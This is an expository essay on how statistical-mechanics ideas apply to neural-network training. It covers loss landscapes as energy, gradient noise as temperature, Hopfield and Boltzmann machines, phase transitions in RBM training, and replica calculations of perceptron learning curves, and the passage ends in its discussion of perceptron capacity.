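# Neural-network training as energy minimisation: what statistical mechanics explains about loss landscapes and what it does not

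## Energy, temperature and entropy in physics and in network training

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the overall behaviour of a system with very many parts, such as a gas or a magnet, from the energies of its possible arrangements. Physicists have applied its methods to artificial neural networks since the 1980s, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks with roots in the physics of magnets. People often compare training a network to letting a physical system settle into a state of low energy. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, notes that the link shows in the field's vocabulary, which includes temperature and entropy. Shared terms do not show that the physics explains training. To judge whether it does, we need to know what each term means in physics, what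 it stands for in a network, and what sets its value.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x, say the pixels of an image, into an output, say a label, through a chain of simple linear and nonlinear steps. The weights w are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and a large network has billions of them. Training begins with random weights and a dataset of n examples, each an input x_i with its correct output y_i. The loss measures how badly the network fits these examples:

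L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i; w), y_i)

Here ℓ is the penalty on one example, such as the squared difference between the output and y_i. The loss over all possible settings of the weights forms a surface called the loss landscape.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. Computing the full gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a random batch of b examples. The estimate is right on average but scatters around the true gradient. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) gives the variance of this scatter as C/b, where C is the covariance of the single-example gradients,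 so smaller batches give noisier steps.

Near a minimum, the shape of the surface depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures, so the basin is steep in directions with large eigenvalues and wide and gentle in directions with small ones. Two minima with the same training loss can differ in their error on examples outside the training set, which is what practitioners ultimately care about.

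### Energy, the Gibbs distribution and free energy

On the physical side, start with a system that has a finite set of configurations. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, a configuration lists the direction, up or down, of each of N atomic spins, which makes 2^N configurations. An energy function, or Hamiltonian, assigns a number E(x) to each configuration x. Hohm introduces this number and the temperature T "without worrying about the physical meaning", since the mathematics does not need one. In equilibrium the system follows the Gibbs distribution, also known as the Boltzmann distribution:

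p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T)

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In laboratory units a constant multiplies T, but theorists usually set that constant to 1. Only differences in energy matter, because the odds of configuration x against configuration y are exp(−(E(x) − E(y))/T). At very high temperature all configurations become nearly equally likely. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability concentrates on the configurations of lowest energy.

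Entropy, S = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is zero if one configuration has all the probability, and ln K if K configurations share it equally. Free energy, F = ⟨E⟩ − TS, is the average energy minus temperature times entropy. At a given temperature T, the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of any distribution, equal to −T ln Z. Raising T increases the weight of entropy relative to average energy.

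Physicists calculate F because measurable quantities are its derivatives. The average energy, for example, is the derivative of F/T with respect to 1/T. A phase transition, such as freezing, occurs at a temperature where the free energy per particle has a kink or its second derivative does not exist. Strictly, this can happen only in an infinitely large system. But a bucket of water has about 10^25 molecules, as Hohm notes, and its free energy changes so sharply at the freezing point that the difference does not matter in practice.

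Some systems have randomness in the energy function itself. A spin glass is a magnet whose energy is E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j, where the s_i are the spins and each coupling J_ij is a random number that stays fixed while the spins move. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) distinguishes it from the thermal disorder that the Gibbs distribution describes. A theory of the typical sample has to average over the couplings, and the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose ln Z is 100 in ninety-nine samples out of a hundred and 200 in the other. The average of ln Z is 101, close to the typical value. The logarithm of the average Z is about 195, far from the value in almost every sample. Theorists therefore average ln Z, although averaging Z is much easier.

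### The usual dictionary

Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), sets out the correspondence between physics and network training that most of the recent literature uses. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the dataset as the counterpart of disorder, comparing its influence on the loss to that of the fixed random couplings in a magnet.

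| Physics | Network training | What determines it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss L(w) | Architecture, penalty ℓ and dataset |
| Configuration | The weights w | The optimiser's current position |
| Quenched disorder | Training data | One draw of n examples, then fixed |
| Temperature | Gradient noise | Roughly η/b, times the scatter of single-example gradients |
| High-entropy region | Wide, flat basin | The volume of low-loss weights, from the curvatures |

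Huang and Deng add that the loss landscape is "not a physical Hamiltonian in a strict sense". It depends on the data, and it typically changes when the training protocol changes. The dependence on data is the less serious difference, since a spin glass's energy also depends on a random draw. The change with training protocol is a bigger problem because an equilibrium calculation assumes a fixed energy function.

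There is more than one way to match physical quantities to parts of a network. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) matches spins to neurons and the couplings between spins to weights. This is the natural mapping for networks whose neurons settle into a pattern while the weights stay fixed. Pei also finds no counterpart in networks for the order parameter, the single quantity that summarises the state of a large system, such as the magnetisation of a magnet. Huang and Deng themselves treat the weights, which vary in other calculations, as quenched disorder (a fixed random background) when they discuss very wide networks before training.

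The analogy is looser still for temperature. If the noise in SGD were the same in every direction and at every point, the weights would eventually follow the Gibbs distribution exp(−L(w)/T), with T set by the noise. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, summarise this as the standard link between training and statistical physics. Real gradient noise varies with direction and position, and whether SGD reaches such a distribution is a separate question.

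Bayesian statistics gives the same formula without any noise. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) treat the summed loss over the dataset as an energy and turn it into a distribution over weights. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior, up to a factor for prior beliefs about the weights, when the temperature is 1 and the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the energy is the average loss instead of the sum, the same distribution has temperature 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For 50,000 images, that is 0.00002.

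*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) also begins from a Bayesian posterior but measures entropy per weight and energy per example. The ratio of weights to examples then takes the place of temperature. A network with 10^8 weights and 10^7 training images has temperature 10 in this sense, regardless of how much noise its optimiser adds.

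In other work, temperature is only a tool of calculation, and the method does not assume that training itself happens at a nonzero temperature. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) puts a Gibbs distribution on the weights, calculates its free energy, and then lets the temperature go to zero, where only the minimiser of the training loss remains. The energy includes an extra term, h times the error on new data, so differentiating the free energy with respect to h and then setting h to zero gives that error.

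For some networks, the loss is literally a physical energy. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trained networks to solve physics equations, including one for the deformation of an elastic solid. They compared minimising the physical energy of the solution with minimising the squared error left when the solution is substituted into the equation. The two landscapes often looked alike, both smooth and close to convex near the solution. Using a physical energy as the loss does not by itself give training a temperature, and in these experiments it did not give the landscape a special shape either.

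### Two basins

A small example shows what entropy can do. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its loss has two minima far apart. Basin A goes down to loss 0 and has curvature 100. Basin B goes down only to 0.1 but has curvature 1. Near the bottom of a basin the loss is L_min + h(w − w_0)²/2, where h is the curvature and w_0 the position of the minimum. Integrating exp(−L/T) over this parabola gives the total Gibbs weight of the basin:

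exp(−L_min/T) × √(2πT/h)

The exponential rewards depth and the square root rewards width. Dividing the result for B by the result for A gives

√(100/1) × exp(−0.1/T) = 10 exp(−0.1/T)

At T = 0.01 this ratio is about 0.0005, and nearly all the probability lies in A. At T = 0.1 it is 3.7. The two basins are equally probable at T = 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. Above that temperature B is more probable, even though no point in B has a loss below 0.1. The free energy difference is F_B − F_A = 0.1 − T ln 10, because B has 0.1 more energy than A and ln 10, about 2.3, more entropy.

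Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the version for many weights, in which the determinants of the two Hessians replace the two curvatures (their definition of temperature differs by a constant factor). If B is a hundred times flatter than A in each of k directions, the prefactor grows from 10 to 10^k and the balance point drops to 0.043/k. With a thousand such directions, entropy outweighs the same difference in loss at temperatures above about 0.00004. This is why physicists expect entropy to matter in networks even when the noise is weak.

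The derivation assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, a ratio of learning rate to batch size that approaches zero, and exponentially long training. Jastrzębski and colleagues call these assumptions too restrictive for practical training. The derivation also requires positive curvature in every direction, because zero curvature would make the basin infinitely wide in the parabolic approximation. Zhang and colleagues warn that networks with more weights than training examples may well have directions of zero curvature.

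### When the comparison says something

Any distribution p that gives every configuration a positive probability can be written in terms of an energy. For any T, defining E = −T ln p makes exp(−E/T) equal to p exactly. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020), a thesis on energy-based models, states that any distribution can take the Boltzmann form with a suitable energy. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) defines the Hamiltonian as minus the logarithm of a probability, a quantity that statisticians call surprisal. This definition is harmless and often convenient, because the logarithm tends to be simpler to handle than the probability. But an energy computed from a distribution cannot then be used to explain that distribution.

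The framing has content when researchers fix the energy and the temperature independently of the result, and the two together predict a measurement that could have come out otherwise. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) works this out for the basic case, where the Boltzmann form is a claim about a family of distributions, one for each temperature. A single distribution can't refute that claim, but the way the odds change with temperature can, because the logarithm of the odds between two configurations must be proportional to 1/T. Halving the temperature, for example, must square the odds. Without an independent thermometer, energy and temperature are determined only up to a common scale, but researchers can still use one pair of configurations to calibrate the temperature and then test whether the odds for all other pairs change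 as predicted.

The test is quite strict for the two basins. The loss difference of 0.1 and the curvatures of 100 and 1 come from the loss function, and the temperature comes from the learning rate, the batch size and the measured scatter of gradients. An experimenter could train the network many times at several noise levels, long enough to reach equilibrium, and count how often it is in each basin. The logarithm of the ratio of counts, plotted against 1/T, should fall on a straight line with intercept 2.3 and slope −0.1. A bent line or a different intercept would count against the Gibbs description. The intercept can be checked even if T is known only up to a constant factor, because that factor changes only the slope. Other kinds of prediction can pass the same test. For example, a zero-temperature calculation that predicts the error on new examples from the loss and the statistics of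 the data could also turn out to be wrong.

### What researchers hope for

Testable predictions are now an explicit goal of the field. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a theory they call "learning mechanics" is taking shape. In their analogy, gradients correspond to forces and the loss to a potential. The theory should describe how the weights move during training through coarse averages, much as the gas law describes pressure without following molecules. As evidence they cite exactly solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. Their seven requirements for the theory include being predictive, with claims backed by simple, repeatable measurements, and being humble, meaning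 explicit about where it stops working. They have good reason for optimism, because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight and gradient, whereas physicists cannot record the motion of every molecule in a gas.

The loss of large models on new data falls as a power law in model size, training data and computation, but Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents. Huang and Deng likewise describe a unified statistical-physics theory as incomplete, and expect a hierarchy of partial theories, each valid in its own regime, rather than a single theory.

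Some of the best predictions also don't use temperature or entropy. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays near that value. This threshold follows from the update rule. In a parabola with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηh|, which exceeds 1 when h is greater than 2/η. In the two-basin example, any learning rate above 0.02 would drive the weight away from the bottom of basin A even without noise. An experimenter who found the network in B would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the result to entropy.

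## Boltzmann machines: networks that have an energy function

Some networks are designed with an energy function, a formula that assigns an energy to every pattern of neuron activity. Their neurons correspond to the spins in a model magnet and their weights to the couplings between spins. The networks and the magnet follow the same equations, so the comparison with physics is exact. Any loss such a network has is a separate quantity from this energy.

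### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from a misspelt author's name and a year. His network has N neurons, each either firing (V_i = 1) or silent (V_i = 0), and a weight w_ij between each pair. At random moments each neuron adds up its input, Σ_j w_ij V_j. It switches on if the total is above a threshold, usually zero, and off if the total is below it. The energy of a pattern of activity is

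E = −½ Σ w_ij V_i V_j

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. If neuron i changes by ΔV_i while the others stay as they are, and if w_ij = w_ji, the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔV_i Σ_j w_ij V_j

A neuron switches on only when its input is positive and off only when its input is negative, so ΔV_i always has the same sign as the input and ΔE is negative. The energy therefore never rises, and because the number of patterns is finite, the network must stop at a local minimum. The proof requires symmetric weights and neurons that update one at a time. Hopfield also simulated 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights. Most runs still reached a stable state, but some cycled or wandered within a small region.

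To store a set of patterns, Hopfield added 1 to w_ij for every pattern in which neurons i and j agree and subtracted 1 for every pattern in which they differ. This takes one pass through the patterns and uses no loss function or gradient descent. With five random patterns stored in 30 neurons, starting states that differed from the nearest pattern in at most five neurons reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. About a tenth of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

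Each added pattern disturbs the recall of the others, and in Hopfield's simulations of networks with N neurons, errors became severe at about 0.15N patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the limit by treating the stored patterns as quenched disorder, averaging ln Z over them, and letting N go to infinity with the ratio α of patterns to neurons fixed. Their order parameter is the overlap m between the network's state and a stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. At zero temperature, a solution with m above zero exists only if α is below about 0.138. Just below that limit, m is 0.967 and about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Above it, recall fails abruptly. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 138 patterns and recall each with about 15 neurons wrong.

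The agreement with Hopfield's 0.15 is less close than it looks. Amit and colleagues used neurons with values +1 and −1, which by Hopfield's account doubles the storage at a given accuracy compared with his 0 and 1. Hopfield also applied a weaker standard of recall. With 15 patterns in 100 neurons, his network recalled only about half the patterns with fewer than five errors. Amit and colleagues' calculation also assumes replica symmetry, a simplification that fails at very low temperature. They expected the correction to raise the limit slightly.

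They also found that the stored patterns are the states of lowest energy only when α is below 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. Recall still works in this range because high energy barriers surround each pattern, so a network that starts near one stays there. A Hopfield network is useful because it stops in a nearby local minimum, since the state of lowest energy would often not be the stored pattern.

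### The Boltzmann machine and its learning rule

For other tasks, such as finding the most plausible interpretation of an image, a nearby local minimum isn't good enough. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, kept Hopfield's energy but made the neurons, which they called units, noisy. Let ΔE_k be the energy with unit k off minus the energy with it on. The unit then switches on with probability

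p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE_k/T))

As T falls to zero, this update rule becomes Hopfield's. At higher T, the network sometimes moves to a higher-energy state, so it can leave a poor minimum. The odds that unit k turns on rather than off are exp(ΔE_k/T), the same as its odds in the Gibbs distribution when the other units are fixed. Each update therefore leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged, and the network approaches that distribution from any starting state. The Gibbs distribution results from the update rule, at a temperature the programmer chooses.

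Some of the units are visible and represent the data, while the rest are hidden and help to capture more complicated regularities. The aim of training is that the machine, running freely, produces visible patterns as often as they occur in the data. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch by

G = Σ P(v) ln [P(v)/P′(v)]

where P(v) is the frequency of visible pattern v in the data and P′(v) its probability under the free-running machine. G is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

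To lower G by gradient descent, we need its derivative with respect to each weight. Set T = 1 and write h for the states of the hidden units. Then

ln P′(v) = ln Σ_h exp(−E(v,h)) − ln Z

The weight w_ij enters the energy only through the term −w_ij s_i s_j, where s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Differentiating the first term gives the average of s_i s_j with the visible units held at v. Differentiating ln Z gives the average of s_i s_j with all units free. Averaging over the data then gives the learning rule, with ε as the step size:

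Δw_ij = ε (⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_model)

A weight grows if the two units it connects are on together more often when the visible units are set to the data than when the machine runs freely. The rule needs only the behaviour of those two units, yet it lowers G, which measures the whole network's error. G can have poor local minima only if the network has hidden units. Ackley and colleagues described their algorithm as very slow.

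### A machine with two units

A simple example is a machine with two visible units, one weight w between them, no thresholds and T = 1. The energy is −w if both units are on and 0 in the other three states, so Z = 3 + e^w and both units are on with probability e^w/(3 + e^w). In the example data, both units are on 70% of the time, and each of the other three states makes up 10%.

At w = 0 all four states are equally likely, and the model's average of s_1 s_2 is 0.25. With ε = 1, the first update adds 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 to the weight. Later updates are smaller and reach zero when e^w/(3 + e^w) = 0.7, which gives w = ln 7, or about 1.946.

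| Weight w | Probability that both units are on | Average energy of the data | Divergence G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.446 |
| 0.45 | 0.34 | −0.32 | 0.264 |
| 1.946 | 0.70 | −1.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | −3.50 | 0.580 |

Running the machine tends to lower its energy, while training lowers G. When the trained machine runs, w stays at 1.946 and the units change. The energy drops to −1.946 when both units come on and returns to 0 when noise switches one off. During training, the weight changes, and G falls from 0.446 to 0 because the new weight gives the four states a different set of energies.

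The last row of the table shows that training involves more than lowering the energy of the data. Raising w to 5 lowers that energy further, but leaves G higher than it was before training, because the machine now has both units on 98% of the time. The usual loss for such a model, the average of −ln P′(v) over the data, equals G plus a constant. In this example it also equals the average energy of the data minus the machine's free energy, −ln Z. The free-energy term stops training from lowering the energy of the data without limit.

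The networks for which Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize have an energy function over neuron states. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes, AI, and the convergence* describes Hopfield's network as retrieving patterns through energy minimisation. Neither man's energy function is a loss over weights, so the prize does not support the idea, sometimes drawn from it, that training any network is a physical process of energy minimisation. Most current networks also learn by backpropagation, which passes error derivatives back through the layers. The article *Boltzmann Machines* explains that the Boltzmann machine learning rule does not need this step.

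### Restricted Boltzmann machines and the cost of sampling

The model average is the part of the learning rule that takes the most computation. An exact calculation sums over every state of the machine, and a machine with 100 units has about 10^30 states. Running the machine and averaging over the states it visits gives an estimate instead, but the machine must first come close to equilibrium, and every change in the weights changes the equilibrium.

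A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) needs less computation because it has no connections within a layer, only between every visible unit and every hidden unit. When the visible units are fixed, the hidden units are independent of each other, so a computer can update the whole hidden layer at once. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) credits this simplification with making RBMs practical for data with many variables. It makes the data average easy to compute, but the model average is still hard. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing the model average exactly takes about 2^n operations, where n is the number of units in the smaller layer.

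Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, avoids the wait for equilibrium. In its shortest form, CD-1, it goes as follows:

1. Set the visible units to a training example and sample the hidden units.
2. Sample new visible units from those hidden units, then update the hidden units once more.
3. Change each weight by ε times the difference between the products v_i h_a in step 1 and in step 2, where v_i is a visible unit and h_a a hidden one.

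The states in step 2 still resemble the training example, so the update is not the true gradient of G, but it can work well. In *Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026), CD-1 was run from five different starting points and brought the weights close to the average of the examples. Another approach keeps the sampling chains running from one weight update to the next instead of restarting them. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used such persistent chains for machines with several hidden layers in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*.

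### Phase transitions during training

Since an RBM has an actual Gibbs distribution over its states, physicists can ask whether that distribution goes through phase transitions as the weights change. Bachtis and colleagues first solved a simple case in which the data form two opposite clusters. Small initial weights grow exponentially along the line between the clusters, and at first the machine's distribution keeps a single peak. When the weights reach a critical size, the peak splits in two, in a second-order transition like the one in which a cooling ferromagnet becomes magnetised. Data with four correlated clusters produce two transitions in turn, the first separating two broad groups and the second dividing each of them.

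They then trained RBMs on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of faces (CelebA) and human genomes. They tracked the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure its strength along separate directions. For a matrix dominated by one singular value w, the theory gives an inverse temperature of w²/16 and a transition at w = 4. Near the transition, the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the machine's samples vary along that direction, should grow as 4/(w_c² − w²), where w_c is the value of w at the transition.

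On the digits, the susceptibility followed this curve over several orders of magnitude, with w_c as the only fitted parameter. When Bachtis and colleagues resized the images, the peak grew with the number of pixels. Near the transition, the curves for the larger images coincided when rescaled with the exponents of the simple magnet. Later directions showed similar peaks near w = 4.

These results pass the two-basin example's test of the energy framing. The energy comes from the model, the effective temperature comes from the weights, and the susceptibility could have followed another curve. The theory predicts the location of the transition less well. The value was 4 for the faces, as predicted, but 4.45 for the digits and 5.25 for the genomes. Those values make w²/16 higher than predicted by 24% and 72%. Bachtis and colleagues had expected the machine's bias terms to raise the critical point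 only slightly. The theory also covers only early training, because the weights later turn away from the main directions of variation in the data. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) likewise describes the transitions after the first two as harder to interpret.

Sampling slows down near each transition. According to the theory, halving the distance to the critical point doubles the time the machine needs to reach equilibrium, and the measured times matched this prediction. Gradient estimates are therefore least reliable just as the machine is learning a new feature.

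Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, solved a model that includes this problem. Its states are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and it has two temperatures, one for sampling states and one for the noise in the weights. The weights start out random and pick up the directions of the data one after another. In early training, direction k stands out from the random background at time

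t_k = −(2/γ) ln(1 − √(γ/η)/c_k)

where c_k is the strength of that direction in the data, γ the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and η the inverse temperature of the weights. With γ = 1 and η = 4, a direction of strength 2 appears at about 0.58 and one of strength 1 at about 1.39. A direction of strength 0.4 never appears, since its strength is below √(γ/η) = 0.5. Simulations of finite networks agreed with the formula.

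The model also has a critical sampling speed. If the persistent chains run more slowly, training settles into a biased state instead of the correct equilibrium. The strongest weights overshoot, and the quality of the generated samples improves and then declines. Stopping early helps here, but not when sampling is fast. Tulinski and colleagues saw the same overshoot in machines trained on protein sequences, though they claim only qualitative agreement. With very fast sampling, the weights in the model settle into a Gibbs distribution of their own, whose energy is the loss including weight decay. This result assumes that the noise in the weights is equally strong in all directions.

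### Treating the neurons of other networks as spins

Most current networks are feed-forward, so signals pass from input to output once and the neurons do not settle into an equilibrium. Researchers can still take the weights of such a network, make each connection work in both directions and study the result as a model of a magnet.

Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, did this with networks that classify handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They proved that the random initial weights define a layered spin glass and calculated the temperature at which it melts. Early in training, a phase with a single ordered state and its mirror image replaced the glass. The melting temperature then rose as a power of training time, and its growth slowed at about the time the error on held-out images levelled off.

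The calculated melting temperature agreed with the value for actual untrained networks, so the mapping correctly predicts a property of the magnet. It is less clear what the mapping predicts about the classifier, which never samples from this Gibbs distribution and has no such temperature. Barney and colleagues traced the changes mainly to the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, which can be calculated without reference to spins. Their suggestion that the ordered state encodes the classification task remains speculation.

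Li (2025) used a similar mapping as a diagnostic in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*. He mapped a trained network to a Hopfield network, sampled 1,000 of the Hopfield network's states at each of several temperatures, and measured their average overlap. At low temperatures, the overlaps were much larger for trained networks than for random ones. Training on wrong labels made large overlaps persist at higher temperatures. When a network was trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the overlap began to rise only after the loss and test accuracy had levelled off.

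The overlap thus contains information that the loss does not, but in that task its later rise brought no gain in accuracy. Li also showed that the change does not appear in histograms of the weights. A harder test would be to predict from the overlaps alone which of several unfamiliar networks had learned from wrong labels, and to compare those predictions with ones based on the largest eigenvalue, which requires no sampling.

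Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, kept the network feedforward, fixed its random weights and treated its output as an energy over possible inputs. With one hidden layer and a sine activation, the low-energy inputs form many separate clusters, whereas with the more common tanh and ReLU activations a single region dominates. Sampling from networks a few hundred neurons wide confirmed the predicted energies. These predictions describe which inputs produce extreme outputs, but they concern untrained networks.

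### Language models tuned by reward

Developers often tune a language model by rewarding good answers while penalising departures from the original model. For a given prompt, training then maximises the average reward ⟨r(y)⟩ minus T times the KL divergence of the tuned model's distribution over answers y from the original distribution π_0(y), where T sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is exactly π_0(y) exp(r(y)/T)/Z, a Gibbs distribution with energy −r(y) in which each answer is also weighted by its original probability. If two answers are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1, then at T = 0.5 this distribution makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Training may not reach this optimum, because the network may be unable to represent it, or training may stop too early or never sample a rare answer with a high reward.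 Developers can measure the gap because a language model gives the probability of any answer. At the optimum, the log odds between any two answers differ from their value in the original model by the difference in reward divided by T.

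## Predicting learning curves for single-layer networks

A Boltzmann machine has a Gibbs distribution over patterns of neuron activity. In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner applied the same mathematics to the weights, treating the training examples as quenched disorder (*Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, 2013). This let physicists calculate what a typical network learns from a random dataset without training one.

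In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) developed this into a general theory of learning. They assume that noisy training brings the weights to a Gibbs distribution at temperature T, with the training error as the energy. From this they calculate the generalisation error, the probability that the network gets a new input wrong, averaged over random datasets. A learning curve plots this error against the number of examples. In general, the number of examples P has to grow in proportion to the number of weights N for the error to fall appreciably, so they let both go to infinity while keeping the ratio α = P/N fixed.

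### A teacher and a student

The simplest case is the perceptron, a single-layer network that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. Each input x has N independent random components. A perceptron with fixed weights w*, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a second perceptron, the student, has to learn the teacher's rule from αN labelled examples. If both weight vectors have length √N, the order parameter is their overlap

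R = w·w*/N

which is the cosine of the angle θ between them. It is 1 if student and teacher agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

The overlap determines the error. Each perceptron's decision boundary is perpendicular to its weight vector, so the two boundaries also meet at angle θ. Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that lie between the boundaries, which make up a fraction θ/π of all directions:

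ε = arccos(R)/π

An overlap of 0.9 gives an error of 14%, and an overlap of 0.99 still gives 4.5%.

Gibbs learning means drawing the student at random from the Gibbs distribution. At zero temperature, this is a random choice among all students that fit every example. To find the learning curve, we need the typical R of such a student at each α.

### An estimate by counting

A rough answer takes only a few lines. The students at angle θ to the teacher occupy a share of roughly (sin θ)^N of all weight vectors. Each of them labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − θ/π, and so fits all αN examples with probability (1 − θ/π)^(αN). The average volume of students that fit the data is therefore, at angle θ,

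exp{N [ln sin θ + α ln(1 − θ/π)]}

The first term is an entropy, which favours large angles because almost all weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the teacher. The second term comes from the constraint of fitting the examples, and it favours small angles. When N is large, nearly all the volume lies at the angle where the sum of the two terms is greatest. At α = 10 this angle is 16 degrees and the error is 8.9%. For large α the error approaches 1/α.

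This estimate averages the volume Z instead of ln Z, so a few unusual datasets push it up. Seung and colleagues call the method the annealed approximation. They found it very good for rules that the student can represent exactly. Here it gives the right power of α, but we need to average ln Z to get the right constant.

### The replica method

Physicists average ln Z with the replica method, which they developed for spin glasses. It has five steps:

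1. Replace the logarithm by powers, using the identity that the average of ln Z is the limit of (1/n) ln(average of Z^n) as n goes to zero.
2. Take n to be a whole number. Z^n then describes n copies of the student, called replicas, that all see the same data.
3. Average over the data. The replicas now affect each other, but for random inputs only through their overlaps with one another and with the teacher.
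4. Let N go to infinity, so that the most favourable overlaps dominate. Usually physicists also assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q, which they call replica symmetry.
5. Treat the resulting formula as if it held for every n, and let n go to zero.

The identity in step 1 is exact. In the first section's example, where ln Z is 100 in 99% of samples and 200 in the rest, (1/n) ln(average of Z^n) falls from 195 at n = 1 to 154 at n = 0.1 and 101.7 at n = 0.01, and it tends to the correct average of 101 as n approaches 0. The risk comes from extending a formula from whole-number n to n = 0 and from assuming replica symmetry, so mathematicians regarded replica results as conjectures for decades.

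### One point on a learning curve

For zero-temperature Gibbs learning, the replica equations simplify. If the teacher is itself a random perceptron, then it is a typical member of the set of students that fit the data. Two students therefore overlap with each other as much as each does with the teacher, and R is the only unknown. For large α, the equations in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) reduce to

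R/√(1 − R) = 0.721α

For a perceptron with 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, α = 10. Squaring both sides of the equation for R gives R² = 52(1 − R), so R = 0.981. The angle is then 11 degrees and the error is 11/180, or 6.1%, compared with 8.9% from averaging Z. As α grows, 1 − R approaches 1/(0.721α)² and the error approaches 0.625/α, so doubling the number of examples halves the error.

A better predictor takes a majority vote among all the students that fit the data. Its error is arccos(√R)/π, which is 4.4% at α = 10 and about 0.442/α for large α. No predictor can do better on average, so this is the Bayes-optimal error.

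We can calculate the whole learning curve, including both constants, from the architecture and the distribution of the data, without fitting to a simulation. An experiment could contradict the predicted curve.

In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formulas for the overlap and the Bayes-optimal error. The proof covers a wide range of single-layer models with random inputs, including those with noisy outputs or mostly zero weights. They also studied generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and of its uncertainty. Two scalar equations predict GAMP's error after every step, and the simulated runs plotted in the paper follow the prediction.

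### How many patterns fit

Gardner originally asked how many examples a perceptron can fit when the labels are random rather than produced by a teacher. In this storage problem, the capacity is the largest α at which some setting of the weights gives zero training error.

For continuous weights the capacity is 2 patterns per weight, which mathematicians knew before Gardner. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways a plane through the origin can divide P points in N dimensions. The fraction of all labellings that a perceptron can fit equals the probability of fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At P = 2N this is exactly one half. The threshold is already sharp with 1,000 weights, where the fraction is 99% for 1,900 patterns but only 1.5% for 2,100.

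Gardner's calculation follows the volume of solutions instead. As α rises, the volume shrinks and the typical overlap q between two solutions grows, until q reaches 1 at capacity. This approach also answers questions that Cover's count does not. Suppose every pattern must lie on the correct side of the boundary by at least a margin κ, so that w·x/√N is at least κ for patterns with label +1 and at most −κ for the others. The capacity is then given by

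1/α_c = average of (t + κ)² over a standard Gaussian t, counting only t > −κ

When κ = 0, the average is one half and the capacity is 2, as Cover found. When κ = 1, the capacity falls to 0.52. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) reports that mathematicians have proved this formula for all κ ≥ 0. Their proofs rely on the problem being convex.

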